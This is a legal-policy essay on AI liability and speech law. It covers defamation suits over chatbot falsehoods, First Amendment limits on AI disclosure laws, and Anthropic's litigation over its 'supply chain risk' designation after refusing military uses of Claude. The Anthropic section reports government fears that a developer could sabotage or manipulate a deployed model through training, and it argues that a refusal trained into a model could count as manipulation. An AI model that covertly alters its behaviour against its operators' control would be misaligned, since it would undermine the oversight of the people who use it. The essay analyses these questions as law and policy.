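In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist who covers guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. The chatbot wrote that Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, stood accused of embezzling money from a gun rights group. Walters had nothing to do with the case, and he sued OpenAI. In May 2025 a Georgia trial judge, Tracie Cason, ruled for the company without a trial, for several independent reasons:

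- **No reasonable reader would have taken the answer as fact.** OpenAI warned users about errors, and ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open the link he gave it. Riehl also had the real complaint, and established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false.
- **Walters did not prove fault.** He had no evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently. Cason reasoned that holding OpenAI liable merely because it knew that ChatGPT makes mistakes would amount to strict liability. She also found that Walters was a public figure and could not meet the higher standard.
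- **Nobody believed the accusation.** Riehl did not publish it, so Walters had lost nothing.

The last reason is the strongest but also the easiest for other plaintiffs to get around. The reasoning on disclaimers would be troubling if courts applied it generally. A newspaper cannot avoid libel liability by printing a notice that some stories may be wrong, and developers advertise chatbots as useful sources of information.

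Suppose that by spending $3 million a year to check accusations against named people before showing them, a developer could prevent 200 false ones that each do $50,000 of harm. If half the victims would otherwise recover damages for that harm, the check would save the company $5 million, or $2 million after its cost. If a general disclaimer defeated every suit, the check would save the company nothing, and it would be $3 million better off relying on the disclaimer.

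Later plaintiffs have tried to avoid the weaknesses in Walters's case. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely connected him with the attack on the US Capitol. He said he had complained months earlier but the falsehoods continued. Meta settled that August and took Starbuck on as an adviser on political bias. In October 2025 Starbuck sued Google, alleging that its models had invented sexual crimes and fake news links to support them. Google asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that Starbuck had not identified anyone the statements had misled. Another plaintiff, the Minnesota solar company Wolf River Electric, says customers cancelled contracts after a Google search summary falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing it. By the end of 2025 no American jury had decided a defamation claim over AI output.

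Complaints matter because a company that has received one can no longer claim ignorance. In *Large Libel Models?* (2023), Volokh proposed that a developer should have to block a specific false accusation once someone has pointed it out with evidence. This would give companies a reason to run a good complaints system. But Judge Wilkinson's objection in *Zeran* applies here too, because the easiest response to any complaint is to stop the chatbot from discussing the subject. In 2025, Google withdrew its Gemma model from a public testing site after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that it had invented a sexual assault allegation against her. Developers could still download the model, and the withdrawal made another embarrassing answer less likely without making the model more accurate.

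### Making companies publish

Courts apply a lenient test to laws that make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells. The test comes from *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisement, and is why the government can require food companies to list ingredients. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that make a company state an opinion or speak about a disputed subject.

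California passed a law in 2022 requiring large social media companies to report to the state on how they defined and dealt with hate speech, extremism, disinformation and other categories of content. X Corp., which owns X (formerly Twitter), sued. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that this requirement was probably unconstitutional. Judge Milan Smith reasoned that whether a post counts as hate speech is controversial, and that the state was making each company express a view on it. A law requiring companies only to publish their existing policies would have been easier to defend. California gave up the disputed reporting requirement in a settlement in February 2025.

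A ruling by the same court three weeks earlier may matter more for AI. Another California law required online services to assess whether their designs could expose children to harmful material, and to write a plan for reducing the risk. The court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment too, because the state was using companies to censor speech on its behalf. An assessment of whether a chatbot could encourage self-harm looks similar, but a chatbot company would be assessing its own product, while the social media companies had to assess their users' posts.

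Judges have started to apply these ideas to AI. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law restricting deceptive AI-generated material about elections. Christopher Kohls had sued after making a parody of a Kamala Harris advertisement with an imitation of her voice. The law allowed labelled parodies, but the required label would have filled the screen. In December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, arguing that it forced the company to speak and to reveal trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

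California's law on frontier models, the most capable ones, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk and a report when they release a model. They must also tell a state agency about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. President Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws told the Commerce Department to look for disclosure rules that might violate the First Amendment. A challenger would argue that catastrophic risk is as controversial as hate speech. California could reply that companies set their own thresholds and report their own tests, so the state is not telling them what to think about the danger.

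The table shows the predicted effects of a broad win for the challengers, in which courts treat AI output as speech and extend *X Corp.* to AI safety reports.

| Duty | Would it survive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test a model or protect its weights from theft | Yes | It regulates conduct |
| Tell users that they are talking to a machine | Yes | A short, undisputed fact |
| Report serious incidents to an agency | Probably | Facts about events, with little burden on speech |
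| Summarise training data | Probably | Facts about a product |
| Direct suicidal users to a crisis line | Uncertain | Factual, but it dictates part of a conversation |
| Publish an assessment of catastrophic risk | Doubtful | It may require an opinion on a disputed subject |
| Keep a chatbot off a lawful subject | No | It restricts content |

Laws against false statements would also survive, because the First Amendment does not protect commercial fraud. But such laws, like the New Mexico penalties against Meta, give companies a reason to promise less. Mandatory publication keeps companies from avoiding liability by saying nothing. If the challengers won, a cautious lawyer would recommend shorter and vaguer reports.

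Companies would still write some assessments, because EU law, which the First Amendment does not limit, requires developers of the most capable models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. American researchers, however, might no longer see the assessment results.

### Anthropic's limits on military use

The US government can also discourage a precaution by punishing the company that takes it. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024 and in July 2025 awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce them, according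 to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. The company dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two, partly because its testing suggested that Claude could not reliably conduct lethal autonomous warfare, and partly because it thought existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits.

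Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth then made formal designations under two statutes. Anthropic had to challenge one in a federal trial court in San Francisco and the other directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

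### Two courts, two answers

Both courts agreed that Anthropic's public advocacy on AI safety was protected speech and that the government had seriously harmed the company, but they disagreed about whether the government acted because of that speech.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She noted that the company had kept similar limits for two years while receiving high security clearances and praise, and that talk of a supply chain risk began only after the dispute reached the press. Hegseth condemned the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement, and the department complained in a four-page memorandum of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Claude was essential, and after the designation an official told Anthropic that a deal was very close. Lin found all this hard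 to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. She also held that the designation violated the statute and that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond beforehand.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government. In the passage on speech quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had argued for AI safety since its founding and that the department had kept buying from it. A long essay by Amodei in January 2026 about the dangers of AI weapons did not end the negotiations, and the government acted only when Anthropic rejected a contract term.

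The timing cannot settle the matter, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a refusal of the contract and a public criticism. Hegseth's threat two days earlier is good evidence for Katsas, since it depended on whether Anthropic signed. But a contract dispute does not explain why the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to refuse a request to authorise a Claude model, or why a military supplier could not use Claude for unrelated work. Lin was reviewing those broader measures, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion from military supply chains under the second statute, so both judges may have been right about the measures before them. *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026), on the law professor Michael Dorf's blog Dorf on Law, had already argued that refusing the terms was not speech, but that Anthropic could still win by showing that the government's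 motive was to punish what the company had said.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that officials worried that Anthropic could change Claude's training, and that it had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. The government can make its case from these concerns without calling Anthropic an enemy. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company may decline the government's business, but that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Anthropic replied that it could not reach a model once the military had installed it on a classified system. Lin found that undisputed, and by then the government was relying on the possibility that Anthropic might secretly alter a new version before it was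 installed.

The D.C. Circuit ruled that this possibility was enough. The second statute covers the risk that someone will "sabotage" a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise manipulate" it. Katsas held that manipulation needs no bad motive, so the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the surrounding words limit "manipulate" to subversive and deceptive acts. Her reading is more convincing, because a supplier that writes a limit into its contract is warning the buyer, which is the opposite of sabotage. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar criticism, though the trade group had filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

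On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that an American company had received less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations. The request was pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. For now, Lin's ruling has cancelled one designation and the other remains in force. The government was expected to appeal against it, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

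### The price of a use limit

Lin stressed that the military may choose its suppliers, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would not oblige it to buy Claude. A developer that insists on a limit would still lose the contract, which for Anthropic was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated that the full set of punitive measures would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026. If that means at least $2 billion, the measures would cost at least 20 times as much as losing the contract alone. The estimate is the company's own, and Lin's first order blocked many of the measures within a month.

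A rule that lets the government impose such costs makes every limit on use less attractive, even to rivals that have never dealt with the military but sell to companies that do. Henderson noted that any replacement for Anthropic would face the same choice. The D.C. Circuit answered the point about remote access by noting that Anthropic shapes each new version of its model through training. By that reasoning, a refusal trained into a model could also count as manipulation, as easily as a contract clause could.

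The First Amendment protects a developer against this only if it has argued in public and can show that officials punished it for doing so. A developer that quietly refuses the same terms has no speech to point to, and would need judges to read the statute as Henderson did. Lin's approach therefore gives companies a reason to explain their limits publicly.

Under the majority's ruling, a supplier is better off warning the military about a model's flaws than restricting its use. It can disclose that a model was unreliable at choosing targets in tests, then sell the model without limits. The warning may also reduce the supplier's liability. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military contractors from some design claims if the government had approved precise specifications and the contractor had disclosed the dangers it knew about. A developer still has a reason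 to report its test results, but it has less reason to run a test whose result might require it, under its own standards, to refuse the sale.
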